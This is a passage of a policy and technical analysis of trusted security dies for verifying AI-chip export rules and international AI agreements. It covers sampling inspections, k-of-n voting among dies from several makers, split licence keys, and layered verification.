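The Act would probably miss most of the compute dies that have the greatest need for a separate trusted die. The original bill, published by the House China Select Committee, covered chips in export categories such as 3A090. Huizenga's version adds more categories and "functionally equivalent or substantially similar items", but limits the rules to data-centre products.

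Under the October 2023 version of category 3A090, a chip's score is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, and chips that score below 1,600 are outside the category. Lightmatter's 2025 processor would score 65.5 × 16 = 1,048, and IBM's HERMES would score about 505. An Nvidia H100 scores almost 16,000. Later revisions may have changed the thresholds, but the two analog machines score far below the chips that the controls target.

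The 2023 wording also refers to chips with digital processing units, so it is unclear whether it covers a die that multiplies with light, however fast the die is. Commerce could perhaps cover a much faster photonic accelerator under the phrase about equivalent items. The wording does not exempt digital accelerators made on older processes, but they would need a great deal of silicon to reach the threshold. Because the Act covers exports, it would also miss accelerators that a country makes for itself.

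### Publishing the design and scanning samples

A buyer who distrusts the exporter's foundry could ask for the trusted die's complete design and compare it with real dies. Petrie and Aarne want such hardware to be open source, so that outsiders can look for backdoors. Ansari notes that earlier work by Petrie and colleagues recommends two existing open designs, OpenTitan and Caliptra, for the guarantee processor.

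The buyer and the exporter would inspect a batch roughly as follows:

1. They agree on the source code of the design and on the layout that software produces from it.
2. The foundry makes 10,000 dies, and a registry lists them all.
3. Each side writes down a secret number and gives the other a hash of it. They then reveal the numbers, add them and use the last four digits to choose a die. If the numbers are 4,318 and 9,207, they choose die 3,525.
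4. They repeat this until they have enough samples.
5. A laboratory that both sides can watch removes the layers of each sample one at a time, photographs them and compares the photographs with the layout.

Neither side can control the choice in step 3, because each commits to its number before it sees the other's. Random choice also matters for the audits in the Chip Security Act. Rehman objects that these "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice, which might give a smuggler time to hide the evidence.

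If the foundry altered 100 of the 10,000 dies, inspectors would need to sample about 300 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If it altered only ten, they would need to sample about 2,600. Ten altered dies would hardly affect a limit on training runs that use thousands of accelerators, but a single one in a military data centre could cause a serious leak. Sampling is therefore better protection against large-scale evasion than against espionage.

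A separate die makes this inspection cheaper. At the assumed price of $1.50 each, 300 trusted dies would cost $450, while 300 accelerators at $5,000 each would cost $1.5 million. The laboratory work would cost far more than the dies, but a small die made at 65 or 90 nm has fewer and larger features to photograph. The inspectors would also need to open some finished packages, because samples taken before assembly cannot show what the integrator does later.

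*Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists comparing the photographs with the design among the open research challenges for on-chip verification. Foundries routinely adjust a layout to make it print correctly, so even an honest foundry's die differs from the agreed file. A dishonest foundry could also change the chemical treatment of a few transistors without moving any wires, and ordinary photographs may not show the change.

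Ansari argues that governance hardware should make tampering evident, as nuclear inspections do, but need not prevent it. This is a sensible standard for attestation in a treaty, where the other states can respond to a compromised die. It is less useful to a buyer who fears a shutdown, because the buyer may find evidence of a backdoor only after somebody has used it.

### Three processors from three makers

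Instead of agreeing on one maker, the parties could put several trusted dies in each package and have them vote on whether the accelerator runs. For example, the dies could come from makers in states A, B and C, and the accelerator would run only if at least two dies approved. There seems to be no published prototype of such a package.

If A's die approves everything, an unlicensed accelerator still can't run, because the other two dies refuse it. If A's die refuses everything, a licensed accelerator can still run with the other two approvals. Two makers who collude can run an unlicensed accelerator or halt a licensed one. Requiring all three approvals would prevent those two makers from running an unlicensed accelerator, but any single maker could then halt every licensed one.

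If k of n dies must approve, it takes k dishonest makers to run an unlicensed accelerator and n − k + 1 to halt a licensed one. These numbers add up to n + 1, so for a given n, raising k makes evasion harder but sabotage easier. The last column assumes that 0.5% of trusted dies fail each year, independently, and that a failed die counts as a refusal.

| Approvals needed | Dishonest makers needed to run an unlicensed accelerator | Dishonest makers needed to halt a licensed one | Accelerators lost each year out of 10,000 |
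|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 1 | 3 | About 0.001 |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.75 |
| 3 of 3 | 3 | 1 | 149 |

Requiring approval from two of three trusted dies looks like the best compromise, and it loses far fewer accelerators than the 50 a year lost with a single one. To tolerate two dishonest makers, the package would need five dies and three approvals.

The makers' loyalties complicate this. If the accelerator is in B's data centre and B wants to cheat, B's die will always approve. The accelerator then stops only if A's and C's dies both refuse. Whenever A and B disagree, C decides, so a two-state treaty would need a third maker that neither state could bribe or threaten. Few countries have both a suitable foundry and that much independence.

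A separate circuit for counting the votes would also need a trusted maker. The package could avoid needing that circuit by sending the signal that enables the accelerator's power supply through three parallel paths, each with two switches in series. A and B control the first path, A and C the second, and B and C the third, so the signal gets through whenever any two approve. The integrator could still add a fourth path that bypasses the vote, so voting doesn't reduce the need for a trusted integrator.

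The dies could also vote on measurements by taking the middle value. If two dies report 5.0 and 5.1 million operations and a third falsely reports 1 million, the middle value is 5.0 million. But if all three dies get their numbers from the compute die, they will all report any false count it sends.

Voting makes surveillance more likely, because any one of the dies can leak what it observes. If each maker has a 10% chance of hiding a leak in its die, the chance of at least one leak rises from 10% with one die to 27% with three. Limiting the dies to power readings or activity counts, instead of the owner's data, could reduce this risk.

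### Splitting the licence key

The parties could instead use one trusted die and divide the key that signs its licences. Suppose the secret key is the number 7. A dealer picks a line that passes through 7 at x = 0, such as y = 7 + 3x, and gives each of the three parties a different point on it: (1, 10), (2, 13) or (3, 16). Any two parties can combine their points to draw the line and find 7. One party alone learns nothing about the key, because a line through its point could cross x = 0 anywhere.

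Real schemes do this arithmetic with remainders modulo a large prime. They can let the parties create the shares and sign a licence together without assembling the key, so nobody has to trust a dealer. If one party loses its share, the other two can continue.

The table's first two results apply here too, with parties in place of makers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. With a licence that expires, enforcement means refusing to sign a renewal. If all parties had to sign every renewal, one party could stop the accelerators alone, contrary to the recommendation. Under a two-of-three rule, stopping them would take two refusals.

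Petrie and Aarne extend the same principle to updates, which the hardware would accept only if enough of the stakeholders named in advance approved them. They also suggest that an update could change the approval rules. This is risky if two of three parties can make such a change, because they could remove the third and then write any rules they liked. Changes to the list of parties should probably need everyone's consent, even if routine renewals don't.

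A split key protects only against misuse of the official key. If the foundry added a second public key to the die, the holder of the matching private key could sign licences alone. The parties would therefore still need to inspect samples of the die. Splitting the key also would not stop the die from leaking data.

### Relying on more than the chip

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* doubts that states can rely on on-chip security yet. The report says that features built into AI chips could give the clearest view of how their owners use them, but that these features face severe problems, including untrusted suppliers. It proposes six layers of verification, each of which should eventually provide evidence without the others:

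- security features in the AI chips;
- network taps that intercept data between chips;
- sensors that measure quantities such as power use;
- whistleblower programmes;
- interviews with staff;
- national intelligence.

A trusted die addresses the supplier problem by coming from a different factory, but the taps and sensors could come from one too. States could also attach some taps and sensors to accelerators they already own, and inspectors can reach a box on a cable more easily than a die inside a package. External devices may therefore be the better first investment for a treaty that only needs evidence. The case for a die is stronger where data stays inside the package or where the parties want to enforce a licence.

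Extra layers help most when they fail for different reasons. If each of the six layers had an independent 50% chance of detecting a violation, all six would miss it 1.6% of the time. If the three technical layers used the same flawed security chip and always failed together, that figure would rise to 6.3%. Using one trusted die design in accelerators, taps and sensors would save money but create this kind of shared weakness.

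*Verifying International Agreements on AI* predicts that violators will be able to get around the technical layers until research and infrastructure have advanced substantially. Whistleblower programmes could start much sooner, though their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. They could also help expose bypass wiring, which inspection of the trusted die would not detect. An integrator that added such wiring to thousands of packages would need designers, machine operators and testers to cooperate, and any of them could report it.
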